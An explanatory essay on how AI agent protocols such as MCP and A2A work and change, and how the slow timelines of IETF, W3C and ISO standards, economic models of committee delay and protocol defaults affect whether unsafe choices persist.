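# Standards Bodies and the Pace of AI Agents: Timelines, Vendor Protocols and Unsafe Defaults

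## What are agent protocols, standards bodies and defaults?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on a person's behalf. It may find and pay for a flight, edit files or write to colleagues, and it chooses many of the steps itself. A chatbot that only answers questions needs little more than a connection to its user, but an agent must also connect to the systems in which it acts, which are usually run by different companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), written by one of its participants, divides agent traffic into human-to-agent, agent-to-tool and agent-to-agent communication. The author saw little need to standardise the first, but expected the other two to need common rules because they often cross from one organisation to another.

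A protocol is a set of such rules. It fixes which messages two programs may exchange, what each message contains and how the receiver should respond. Without one, developers build every connection by hand, and A2A Project's *What is A2A* gives the many custom links that result as the reason for a shared language. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services could take a thousand custom connectors, whereas with a shared protocol each of the 110 programs implements the rules once.

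Two of the best-known agent protocols came from companies. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it tasks.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller in New York asks an assistant to arrange a week in Barcelona from 15 June. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the assistant application the *host*. For each service it uses, the host runs a *client*, a component that manages one connection to a *server*. The server is a program that offers the service's functions, and it can run on the traveller's computer or on a machine elsewhere.

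The client first sends the travel server a `tools/list` message. The server returns a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies the information the tool needs. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* describes much the same trip. Its flight tool is called `searchFlights` and needs an origin, a destination and a date. The host gives the list to the model, which uses it to pick a tool and fill in the fields.

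Next the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the values New York, Barcelona and 15 June. Since the July 2026 revision, each request also includes the protocol version and details of the client, which the two sides used to exchange once in an opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server queries the airlines and returns the available flights. The host adds them to the text the model works from, and the model can then book a hotel, block out the week in the traveller's calendar and email an out-of-office note.

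The server can also answer a call by requesting input from the traveller. The client displays a form, then repeats the original call with the answers attached. In a sample form from the Model Context Protocol's guide to clients, the traveller confirms flights and a hotel for $3,000 and can add $150 travel insurance, which is off by default.

Several parties have to trust each other for this to work. The traveller relies on the host to show what is about to happen and to ask first. The host relies on a server whose code it does not control. The model relies on the tool's description, which the server's owner wrote and could have written dishonestly. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients must distrust notes describing a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but the host and its user decide which servers to trust. The server also has to identify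 the caller. Booking.com instructs developers, in its guide *Build a custom integration*, to include authentication headers when they connect to its MCP server.

Now suppose the hotel chain has its own agent, which can check rooms, suggest alternatives and take a booking. The assistant could hand over that part of the trip through A2A. It would first fetch the hotel agent's Agent Card, a small file at a fixed location on the agent's web domain. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a manifest of who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.

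The assistant then sends a message, which has its own identifier and one or more parts containing text, files or structured data. Here, one line of text is enough to request a double room in Barcelona from 15 to 22 June for at most $200 a night. The request's headers contain the protocol version and the assistant's credentials. The hotel agent can reply at once, or it can open a *task*, a unit of work with an identifier and a state. The state might be "working", then "input required" while the hotel agent waits to hear whether the traveller wants a sea view, and finally "completed". The hotel agent returns the booking confirmation as an *artifact*, A2A's term for what a task produces.

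Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, distinguish the protocols by the relationship between the two sides. With MCP, the assistant's host controls the connection and calls a function whose inputs and results are defined in advance. An A2A agent decides for itself how to complete the work. The assistant can see the hotel agent's card, the messages and the task's progress, but not the hotel agent's model, memory or plan. The hotel agent may well use MCP to query the hotel's room database.

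That arrangement requires more trust, because an Agent Card is the hotel agent's description of itself. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards digitally, and clients should verify a signature if they find one, so an unsigned card is still valid. Even a good signature shows only who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. The hotel agent, in turn, must decide whether the assistant really acts for the traveller. The IETF post describes a similar problem with a restaurant reservation, where it is unclear how a booking agent would get access to the diner's credentials and how the diner could limit what it learns. A2A relies here on older web standards, including TLS, which encrypts connections, and OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password.

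### Standards, specifications and the bodies behind them

A protocol's specification is the document that sets it out. Anyone can write one, and A List Apart's *Standardization and the Open Web* notes that although every standard has a specification, many specifications never become standards.

A *consensus standard* is one that a body has adopted after open or national-member review, in which it had to address serious objections. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that in an open process even a powerful company faces scrutiny from competitors, technical experts, civil society and occasionally governments. A *de facto standard* is a specification that most of a market uses, whether or not it went through such a review. A standard can be both. The data format JSON, which MCP and A2A can both use for messages, has separate consensus specifications from the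 IETF and the standards group Ecma.

An *open-source project* is code, often with a specification, that anyone may use and modify under a public licence. Its maintainers decide which changes to accept. MCP and A2A are both open-source projects. A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* opens by describing A2A as "an open standard", and it is open in the sense that anyone can read and implement it. But Google published A2A, and Anthropic published MCP, without first taking them through a consensus process.

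Four kinds of organisation matter here.

**The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)** has written standards for the internet since 1986. It has no formal membership, so anyone may join its mailing lists and working groups. The groups decide by rough consensus rather than formal vote (Ford, 2005, *How to take part in IETF activities*), and a steering group then approves the standards. Use is voluntary. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from IETF participants' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement.

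**The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)** writes standards for the web, such as those for page styling and accessibility. Companies, universities and other organisations pay to be members. Their representatives and invited experts work in groups that seek consensus, and the members review the result before W3C publishes it as a "Recommendation". Following a Recommendation is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, as some accessibility laws do.

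**The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)** publish standards on a wide range of subjects and handle information technology through a joint committee. Each member country has one national body, which sends experts to draft standards and votes on the drafts. A standard is binding only where a government, regulator or customer requires it.

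**Industry consortia** are member-funded groups that maintain specifications or code outside the formal standards bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A. Companies pay for membership, but each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. Under MCP's November 2026 release plan, for example, a group of Core Maintainers has a say in which proposals enter each version. Developers can ignore the resulting specifications, but their software may then not connect to anyone else's.

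### How a protocol sets a default

A *default* is what a system does when the person deploying it changes nothing. Leaving travel insurance unselected is one example. An *unsafe default*, such as a factory password shared by every home router of the same model, leaves users exposed to a foreseeable attack unless they act.

A protocol sets some defaults outright, by giving a meaning to missing information. If an A2A request has no version header, the receiver treats it as version 0.3, not as the latest version. Other defaults follow from how strongly the specification words a rule. Both MCP and A2A take their key words from Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, a short IETF document that gives ordinary verbs exact meanings:

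- **MUST** marks an absolute requirement.
- **SHOULD** means that there may be "valid reasons in particular circumstances" to ignore the rule, but only after carefully weighing the consequences.
- **MAY** marks something truly optional.

The choice of verb determines what software can leave out and still conform. In MCP's July 2026 revision, there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a tool call. A developer with a considered reason can therefore build an assistant that runs every call without asking, and nobody checks how carefully the developer considered it. In the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" is in lower case, and the document gives the key words their formal force only in capitals. It also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level.

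There is a reasonable argument for using SHOULD instead of MUST. An older MCP feature let a client name the folders in which a server should work. The specification said that servers SHOULD respect those limits, not that they MUST enforce them, because, as Model Context Protocol explained, servers run code that the client cannot control. A MUST that nobody can verify may give users false comfort. But Bradner expressly allowed MUST for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, and warned that most implementers would lack the experience of the people who wrote the specification. A developer who reads SHOULD may not know the risks of ignoring it.

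Software can also break a safety rule without producing the errors that usually follow from breaking a message format rule. When a client asks for a tool that does not exist, it gets an error and the developer fixes the mistake. But an assistant that never asks for confirmation still works, and some users will prefer it that way.

Most developers start from a ready-made library and sample code, which determine many details that the specification leaves open. The JavaScript example in Ghumare's guide to A2A sets up a server with an option named `noAuthentication`. That is reasonable for a demonstration on one's own machine, but a developer who copies the example unchanged will have an agent that accepts requests without credentials. Software can also be safer than the specification requires. For example, a host may ask for approval before every tool call, which MCP only recommends.

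Accounts of a specification sometimes differ from its text. Ghumare writes that A2A's basic send operation waits, by default, until the task finishes or needs something from the client. A published copy of the A2A Project specification, possibly from a different revision, contains a sentence requiring the operation to return immediately. Developers relying on one or the other could build clients that behave quite differently.

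### Three ways to be late

"Standards are slow" can mean at least three things. *Publication time* runs from the first formal draft of a standard to its publication. *Response time* runs from the exposure of a flaw to the publication of a specification that fixes it. *Deployment lag* runs from the publication of a fix to its use in most installations. An invented protocol shows how they fit together:

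| Month | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers submit the first formal draft | |
| 30 | The standards body publishes the standard | Publication time: 30 months |
| 36 | Researchers expose a flaw | |
| 45 | The body publishes a corrected specification | Response time: 9 months |
| 69 | More than half of installations use the correction | Deployment lag: 24 months |

In this example, most installations stay open to a known attack for at least 33 months, and the standards body accounts for only nine of them. The rest depends on library authors, vendors and whoever has to install the update. Library authors alone can take months. A2A's version 1.0 specification froze in March 2026, and according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, its stable JavaScript library arrived four months later.

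A company that publishes its own protocol can avoid most of the 30 months. It can perhaps also shorten the nine months, since fewer people need to agree. It has much less control over the last 24, which depend on its *installed base*, the systems already running the protocol. It also loses the chance for a long review to catch problems before anyone depends on the design. If the company ships in month 0, a standards body that finishes a safer alternative in month 30 has to persuade people to replace something that already works.

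The two questions are whether consensus standards can keep pace with agents and, if they cannot, whether the unsafe choices in the first protocols persist.

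## How long does a consensus standard take, and why?

The invented protocol above took 30 months from first draft to publication, and real ones often take longer. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) measured that interval for documents in the RFC series, which includes IETF standards and many documents that are not standards. In 2020 the median was 1,170 days, a little over 38 months. At that pace, a draft submitted at the start of 2025, weeks after Anthropic introduced MCP, would be published in March 2028.

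The formal rules account for only part of the time a standard takes. Their fixed waiting periods add up to weeks at the IETF and less than a year at ISO. Most of the remaining time goes to reaching agreement or waiting for participants who have other jobs.

### From first draft to published standard

At the IETF, anyone can start by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no status as a standard and expires after six months unless its authors revise it. If no working group covers the subject, the draft's supporters can request a BoF ("birds of a feather") session, where participants discuss whether the IETF should take on the problem and whether enough people will do the work. Most BoFs take place at the IETF's three annual meetings, so supporters who miss one may wait four months for the next. If the session goes well, the steering group can charter a working group to write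 the standard within a stated scope.

The working group adopts a draft and revises it, largely by email, until its chair judges that the group has reached rough consensus. No rule sets a threshold, but *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), an economic study of the IETF, puts it at well over 51 percent of active participants. The chair makes a last call for comments within the group. The steering group then makes a last call to the whole IETF, which lasts at least two weeks, and reviewers from other fields, including security, read the draft. The steering group can approve the draft, ask for changes or send it back. After approval, the RFC Editor prepares the text and the authors check the edits.

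The IETF process produces a Proposed Standard, and most never advance further. A specification needs several interoperable implementations to become a full Internet Standard, according to *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020).

At the W3C, a chartered working group publishes a First Public Working Draft and invites outside comments. When the group thinks the design is finished, it publishes a Candidate Recommendation so that developers can build it and report what breaks. The comment period is at least 28 days. The group must also show that the design works in practice, usually with two independent implementations of each feature. W3C's members then have at least 28 days to review the result before it becomes a Recommendation. The patent rules impose a longer minimum. Companies in the group promise free licences to any of their patents that the standard needs, but they have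 150 days after the first public draft to exclude a patent from that promise. If the Candidate Recommendation adds material that requires another patent, they have 60 days after its publication to exclude that one. W3C sets no target length for the whole process.

ISO and the IEC rely on votes by national bodies, so their procedure has the most waiting built in. These are ISO's usual periods:

| Stage | What happens | Voting period |
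|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies decide whether to start and who will send experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | The experts write a working draft | none |
| Committee draft | National bodies on the committee comment | at least 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO prepares and releases the standard | none |

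If each vote happens once, voting takes 40 weeks. Translation can add more time, and a failed vote sends the draft back. But members can skip the approval vote if the enquiry succeeds and the draft needs no technical changes. When a project starts, the committee chooses a track of 18, 24 or 36 months from the project's approval to publication. ISO can cancel a project that overruns.

A consensus standard is supposed to need more than a winning vote. The joint ISO/IEC rules, quoted in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), define consensus partly by "the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important interest. A determined objector can therefore take up months of a committee's time without having the votes to win.

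### Measured times

Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, picked 20 documents at random, took the dates of each stage from the IETF's records and asked the authors what had caused the delays. Three of the 20 came through the Independent Stream, a route for documents that the IETF does not endorse. The other 17 took about 40 months on average:

| Stage | Average days |
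|---|---|
| First draft to adoption by a working group | 251 |
| Adoption to IETF-wide last call | 748 |
| Last call to steering-group approval | 110 |
| Approval to publication | 104 |
| Total | 1,213 |

Huitema gives the average total as 1,200 days, but one row of the original table repeats the figures from the row above it. Correcting that row with the document's actual dates raises the average to 1,213 days. Either way, more than four-fifths of the time passes before the wider IETF formally reviews the draft.

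The time varies widely between documents. One eight-page standard took 327 days. It covers running WebSockets, which keep a live connection open between a browser and a server, over a newer version of the web's main protocol. A redesign of part of a routing protocol took 1,871 days. Huitema warns that the sample is too small for general statistics, since one unusual document can move the average by weeks.

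However, the much larger dataset of McQuistin and colleagues also shows a slowdown. It covers 5,707 RFCs published from 2001 to 2020, and the median time rose from 469 days to 1,170 over that period. Huitema also sampled earlier years, and the medians were 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. If those small samples are representative, most of the slowdown had happened by 2008.

Both studies count only drafts that became RFCs, so the average leaves out subjects on which the IETF never reached agreement, even though anyone who needed a standard for them is still waiting. In 2020, contributors submitted 7,547 drafts, presumably including many revisions, and 309 RFCs came out.

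The last stage can also be very slow. Around mid-December 2025, the RFC Editor's *Publication Queue* listed a 32-page draft on cable networks that had waited 188 weeks and a six-page draft that had waited 101. Both belonged to clusters, or groups of documents linked by their references. The RFC Editor generally holds a document until the ones it depends on are ready, so a short, finished text can wait for a long, unfinished one. These waits are extreme and are a poor guide to the typical one.

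Figures for the other bodies are rougher. The publication dates of some well-known W3C standards show a similar spread. WCAG 2.1, an update to the accessibility guidelines, took 15 months from first public draft to Recommendation. Web Authentication, which underlies passkeys, took 33 months, and HTML5 took 81. At the IEC, the mean development time in the 1991 annual report was 87 months, according to Farrell and Simcoe. In its 1999 report, the IEC said it had developed 20 percent of its standards in under three years. The tracks of 18 to 36 months are much shorter, but they are targets that a committee can miss.

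### Writing, waiting and editing

The IETF's records do not show how much time a working group spends writing and how much it spends waiting. The authors' explanations to Huitema help separate the two.

Some long projects involved a lot of work. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the encryption protocol, took 1,576 days, of which 1,400 were in the working group. Participants wrote 29 drafts and built several implementations, while researchers analysed the design and checked parts of it mathematically. Tests on real networks exposed problems when the specification was almost ready. The routing redesign took even longer, partly because the group waited for implementations and partly because its first plans for running old and new versions together were too complex.

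Other documents spent most of their time waiting. One eight-page extension to TLS took over three years. It went to two existing groups before the area directors, who oversee groups in a given field, decided it needed a new one. Setting up that group meant organising a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) meeting and agreeing a charter, and some of the companies that had planned to implement the extension lost interest, perhaps because of the delay. An experimental document on multicast took more than four years. Its authors said they had not pushed it hard and had built implementations in the meantime.

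CUBIC, a method computers use to adjust how fast they send data, is more directly relevant to vendor protocols. Its designers first defined it in 2005. Linux soon included it, and other major operating systems followed. The first Internet-Draft came in 2014 and the RFC in 2018. The authors told Huitema that the RFC had not been a high priority because CUBIC was already in wide use, and at one point only one of them was still working on it. The review led to bug fixes in several operating systems, but it came after the main deployment decisions and depended on people who had little reason to hurry.

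Delay also affects documents meant to make systems safer. In 2017 a working group drafted a ten-page recommendation to stop using two obsolete encryption methods in Kerberos, a login system common in company networks. The group needed only 76 days, although a similar draft had already stalled elsewhere. Approval took another 313 days, much of which passed while the steering group considered how to label an older document and nobody pressed for an answer. The authors' final check took 99 days, mostly because one of them was busy with steering group duties. Systems remained exposed even after publication because software makers were removing the old methods "very slowly".

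The final check is called AUTH48 because authors were once expected to finish it in 48 hours. In Huitema's sample it took an average of 35 days, excluding one extreme case, after 59 days of preparation by the editors. Publishing every document on the day of its approval would save about three and a half months out of 40, which would be worthwhile but would still leave the IETF slow.

Working groups have become slower, and McQuistin and colleagues found that publication time was strongly correlated with the number of drafts. They take this as a sign that the time is spent changing the document. That is only partly convincing, because a draft expires after six months without a revision, so a stalled document also collects new versions. Longer documents don't explain the slowdown, since the median page count stayed about the same. Newer RFCs cite more earlier documents and, at least until about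 2010, contained more formal requirements per page, but neither change was strongly correlated with publication time.

In 2000, 5.5 percent of RFC authors exchanged messages with more than 25 people during the year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that this wider discussion may explain some of the increase in publication times. Having more correspondents can improve review, but it can also just mean that there are more people to satisfy.

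### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Companies often have a reason to prefer a particular design, such as a product ready to ship or a patent on part of the design. Simcoe modeled how these interests affect a standards committee and tested the model on the IETF.

In the model, each member sponsors one proposal. In every round, members pay a cost for taking part and come up with a new idea, which they keep if it is better than their last one. The member with the best proposal then offers it to the others, perhaps with concessions such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. The committee adopts it only if everyone accepts. Two quantities determine how long that takes:

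- **ω** is the private benefit of having one's own proposal chosen.
- **γ**, between 0 and 1, is how much a concession is worth to those who receive it, for each unit that it costs the winner.

Some delay is useful here because the proposals improve. If ω is zero, nobody minds whose design wins, and the committee stops searching at the point that is best for its members as a whole. The same happens if γ is 1, because the winner can compensate everyone else in full. But if winning matters and concessions are inefficient, the committee searches for too long. Members reject a good proposal, hoping their own will be ahead in the next round, and the winner cannot profitably concede enough to make them stop.

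Simcoe tested this on drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was turning from a research network into a business. The private sector's share of participants grew from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001. Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by the share of .com and .net domains on its mailing list, a measure he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

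Groups with many companies might also have the hardest problems, so simply comparing groups would be misleading. Simcoe therefore used the groups' informational and experimental documents as a control. These go through the same steps as standards but carry no endorsement, so companies have much less to fight over. Hard subjects would slow both kinds of document in commercial groups, while fights over the standard would slow only the standards.

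The results are consistent with conflict over a standard slowing its development. In a comparison of 773 standards with 393 control documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard's development relative to the controls. A rise of 30 points, about what the IETF experienced, therefore added 234 days, or nearly eight months. The estimate was 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, and 12.3 with a method that allowed for authors moving a contested draft off the standards track. The size of the effect is uncertain, but all three estimates show a slowdown. The published article, Simcoe (2012), also links the slowdown to such conflict.

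Even so, 234 days is less than half of the increase over the same years. Standards first drafted in 1993 took an average of 490 days to reach their final revision, and those from 2001, the slowest year, took 1,002. A growing commercial share cannot easily explain the rise since then either, because that share was already above 80 percent. Academics' share of RFC authors grew after 2001, from 8.1 to 13.6 percent in 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues. However, Simcoe found that each point of commercial participation added more time in later years, so commercial conflict may still be part of the explanation.

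The effect was largest in the groups working on applications and on transport, the layer that carries data between programs. Simcoe's explanation is that the lower layers were already settled, while new products kept appearing in the upper ones. Agent protocols are also near the top, and several large companies have products that depend on them. I expect a committee that started work on an agent protocol without an existing draft would take longer than the IETF's average, though no study has measured this for agents.

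### What a deadlock costs

Farrell and Simcoe use a simpler model that is easier to put numbers into. Two companies each have a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. They cannot compromise or pay each other, so each holds out until one gives in. If the chosen design has quality q, its sponsor receives W × q and the other company receives L × q, with W larger than L. A company with a better proposal is willing to wait longer, so the better design wins.

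Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner takes 60 percent of the value and the loser 40 percent, and both discount future income at 10 percent a year. The advantage of winning, which Farrell and Simcoe define as (W − L) / L, is then 0.5. With these numbers, their formula for how many years a company holds out becomes:

t(q) = −(0.5 / 0.1) × ln(1 − q²)

The weaker company's proposal determines the delay, because that company gives in first. Here are two cases, with the result of tossing a coin on the first day for comparison:

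| Quality of the two proposals | Delay | Present value of the committee's choice | Average value of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 27 months | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 6 months | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the first case, the committee picks the better design, but the delay loses a fifth of that design's value, so choosing at random at the start would have been better. In the second, one proposal is much worse, so its sponsor gives in quickly and the wait is worthwhile. Long deadlocks are most likely when both designs are good, which is when the choice between them matters least.

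Impatience does not reduce the loss. At a discount rate of 50 percent a year, which might suit a very fast market, the first delay shrinks from 27 months to about five, but each month of delay loses more value, and the companies still lose a fifth of the value overall. Reducing the advantage of winning, for instance through rules on patent licensing, does reduce the loss, and if W equals L there is no delay. The model may also overstate how well committees work, since it assumes that only quality makes a company willing to wait, whereas a large company may hold out simply because it can afford to.

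### Committees and markets

The alternative to a slow committee is to let companies ship their designs and see which one wins. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two. In its market model, each company makes an irreversible choice. This works if one company moves first and the others follow, but if two companies commit to different designs at once, the market splits. In its committee model, the companies negotiate before anyone commits.

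The committee was slower but more likely to end with everyone on the same standard, and it gave the better result even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies negotiate but any of them may go ahead alone, did better still. In that system, a company tired of waiting can end the deadlock by shipping. The mixed system looked more like a pure committee when coordination mattered more relative to the conflict over whose design won.

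These results partly support what Anthropic and Google did. A company that ships early can give everyone else something to agree on without necessarily undermining a committee. But the comparison depends on what counts as a good result. The 1988 model does not distinguish designs by quality the way Farrell and Simcoe's later model does, and they note that a coin toss beats the 1988 model's committee when the two sides are evenly matched. Their own model measures performance by the payoffs of the participating companies, and they acknowledge that users' interests may differ. An unsafe default that harms customers but not its makers would not affect that measure, although it is one of the main things a review should catch.

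### What the time buys

The clearest benefit is review by people who did not write the design. TLS 1.3 is the best example in Huitema's sample, because outside researchers analysed it while the working group could still change it. A company can also hire reviewers or publish a draft for comment, but it can ignore any objections and ship anyway.

Patent disclosure is another benefit. As Simcoe describes, standards bodies require participants to reveal relevant patents and to license essential ones on reasonable terms. A developer who builds on the standard is less likely to face an unexpected demand for royalties, though companies outside the process have made no such promise. Disclosure takes some time, as W3C's exclusion periods show, but far less than three years.

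Independent implementations test whether outsiders can build working software from the specification alone. If two teams read a sentence differently, their programs will fail to connect, which exposes the ambiguity. *HTTP Cookies*, a 2001 account, describes an IETF rule that required at least two independent implementations before a specification could advance from Proposed Standard to Draft Standard. The IETF has since abolished the Draft Standard level, and the requirement now applies only to full Internet Standards. A Proposed Standard may have very few implementations. One routing standard in Huitema's sample took 1,612 days and had "at least one partial implementation", while TLS 1.3 had 21 implementations.

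There is little evidence that slower standards are better. In earlier versions of the study, Simcoe found that standards with longer delays received more citations, while other RFCs showed no such pattern. That would fit committees taking longer to improve quality, but Simcoe points out that important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

Citations are a poor measure of quality. When Huitema counted them in 2019, the WebSockets standard had one citation, although both Firefox and Chrome had implemented it. The three documents that Huitema rated as highly deployed had taken 327, 1,214 and 1,576 days, so wide use did not depend on a long process. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs tended to succeed when they built on existing work and had well-defined requirements and a clear area of use, all of which a working group can aim for without taking longer.

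For unsafe defaults, the most useful comparison would be the number of security flaws found after publication in fast and slow standards. Huitema suggested studying such flaws but did not count them.

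## How fast do agents and their protocols change?

The first version of MCP is dated 5 November 2024, and the fifth came out less than 21 months later, on 28 July 2026, by the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In 2020, the IETF took a median of 1,170 days, almost twice as long, to produce a single RFC. How much this difference matters depends on which parts of the protocols keep changing.

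### Five versions of MCP

Each MCP version takes its date as its name.

| Version | Days since the last | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | | First version. Remote servers needed two web addresses and had to keep track of sessions |
| 2025-03-26 | 141 | One address replaced the two, and sessions became optional |
| 2025-06-18 | 84 | Removed batching, which let a client send several messages together. Added structured results, and forms for asking the user for information |
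| 2025-11-25 | 160 | Added experimental support for long-running work, called Tasks, and more kinds of default value in forms |
| 2026-07-28 | 245 | Removed the opening handshake and sessions, moved Tasks into an optional extension and deprecated three core features |

The mean gap between versions is 157.5 days, but it averages only four gaps, and the latest is the longest at 245 days. The next should be just as long, because in November 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) moved its target for the next version from December to 30 March 2027. After that, the maintainers plan a version every six months.

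Much of the November 2025 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) covers additions and the project's own procedures, which developers of existing servers could mostly ignore. Other versions removed features that developers might already have used. For example, the March 2025 version included batching, but the version released 84 days later removed it (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Developers have been getting more time to test new versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* gave them 14 days to try the November 2025 version before its release. They had about ten weeks with the July 2026 version, which broke much more.

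### A2A's new message format

Google introduced the A2A protocol in April 2025. Version 0.3 followed in July and version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and both broke existing software. Version 0.3 moved the Agent Card from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`, so clients that looked for the old filename could miss it. The notes for the Python library, A2A Project's *github a2aproject/a2a-python v0.3.0* (2025), list the move among five breaking changes, although the library could still serve the card at the old path.

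Version 1.0 changed almost every message. These are some of the differences that Ghumare lists, applied to the hotel booking:

| Part of the exchange | In 2025 | In version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | `tasks/send` or `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A line of text | `{"kind": "text", "text": "A double room"}` | `{"text": "A double room"}` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
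| Where to reach the agent | one `url` | an ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |

In the old format, a `kind` label identified each part as text, a file or data. In the new one, the field name identifies the type, so a program written for the old format looks for a label that no longer exists. Similarly, an assistant that waits for the word `completed` may not recognise `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, and could keep waiting after the hotel agent has made the booking.

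The official libraries have a compatibility mode for version 0.3, which spares many developers this problem, but the libraries for 1.0 came out months apart. A2A Project (2026) released the Go library on 17 March, four months before the stable JavaScript library. The Java library took six months and seven pre-releases, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*. Companies whose agents use different languages therefore could not all move to 1.0 at the same time.

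Some of the changes fixed weaknesses. Before 1.0, a client that lost its task identifiers could not recover them. The new `ListTasks` operation lists the client's tasks and can filter them by state.

### Why MCP removed its sessions

The largest reversal in either protocol was MCP's removal of its handshake and sessions. Under the November 2025 version, the traveller's assistant had to go through several steps before it could search for flights on a remote server:

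1. The client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version and a list of what it could do, such as display a form.
2. The server replied with the version to use and its own list of features. It could also issue a session ID, a code that tied later requests to this exchange.
3. The client confirmed with an `initialized` message.
4. The client sent the flight search, with the session ID if it had received one.

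Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that every client had to complete the handshake, but a server could choose not to create a session. Accounts of the change often treat the handshake and the session as one thing.

Sessions suited the setting Anthropic designed MCP for. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes that setting as a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connected to a server program on the same computer. The single copy of the server can keep information about its only client for as long as the connection lasts.

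A busy travel company runs many copies of its server. A load balancer spreads incoming requests among them, so it might send the handshake to one copy and the flight search to another. The second copy has no record of the session, and slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026) show it returning a "not found" error.

Operators could work around this by making the load balancer send each client to the same copy every time, or by keeping sessions in a shared store that all the copies could read. Both workarounds made a server harder to run than an ordinary website. Operators had to move active sessions or let them finish before updating a server, according to *The next generation of MCP*, an account from the hosting company Cloudflare (Carey, 2026). If a copy crashed, its clients might have to reconnect.

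Since July 2026, the client can send the flight search without a handshake first. The request carries the information the handshake used to supply, so any copy of the server can answer it. The client can send `server/discover` beforehand to check what the server supports, but it doesn't have to. If the server has to keep track of a half-finished booking, it returns an identifier, which the model includes in its next call.

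The work for operators depended on what they had built. Cloudflare's new software accepts requests from 2025 clients that did not use sessions, so most clients could reconnect without changing their settings. Operators whose servers relied on sessions had to pass identifiers instead everywhere the code used them, and replace any user prompt that needed an open connection. Anyone who had built on the experimental version of Tasks had to move to a new design. The error code for a missing resource also changed. For servers that depend heavily on sessions, Carey recommends running the old and new versions side by side, moving features across and closing the old one when its sessions have ended.

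Cloudflare had to adapt too. In March 2025 it released McpAgent, a component that stored the state remote MCP servers needed. Sixteen months later, the protocol no longer required it.

Progress in AI does not explain this reversal. Passing an identifier in each request is what web services "have always done", according to Model Context Protocol itself. Reviewers who had run large websites might well have objected to sessions in 2024, though that would have taken some foresight because the protocol then mostly connected programs on one computer.

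The project also took about 13 months to go from debating the change to making it. Participants were debating it by June 2025, according to a project announcement reposted in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes*. The November 2025 version did not include it. In December, *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*, by two maintainers, Van Gent and Smith (2025), described these connections as a bottleneck for large deployments. The change came seven months later.

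### How fast the agents improve

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks agents by their *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

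p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

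In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days among models released since 2023. At the faster rate, it grows by a factor of 2.3 over the mean gap between MCP versions and 3.7 over the latest gap. Over the 1,170 days that an RFC typically takes, it would grow by a factor of about 490 at the faster rate and about 60 at the slower one. Even the lower figure implies that agents could be doing very different work by the time a standard is ready, though neither figure is a safe forecast.

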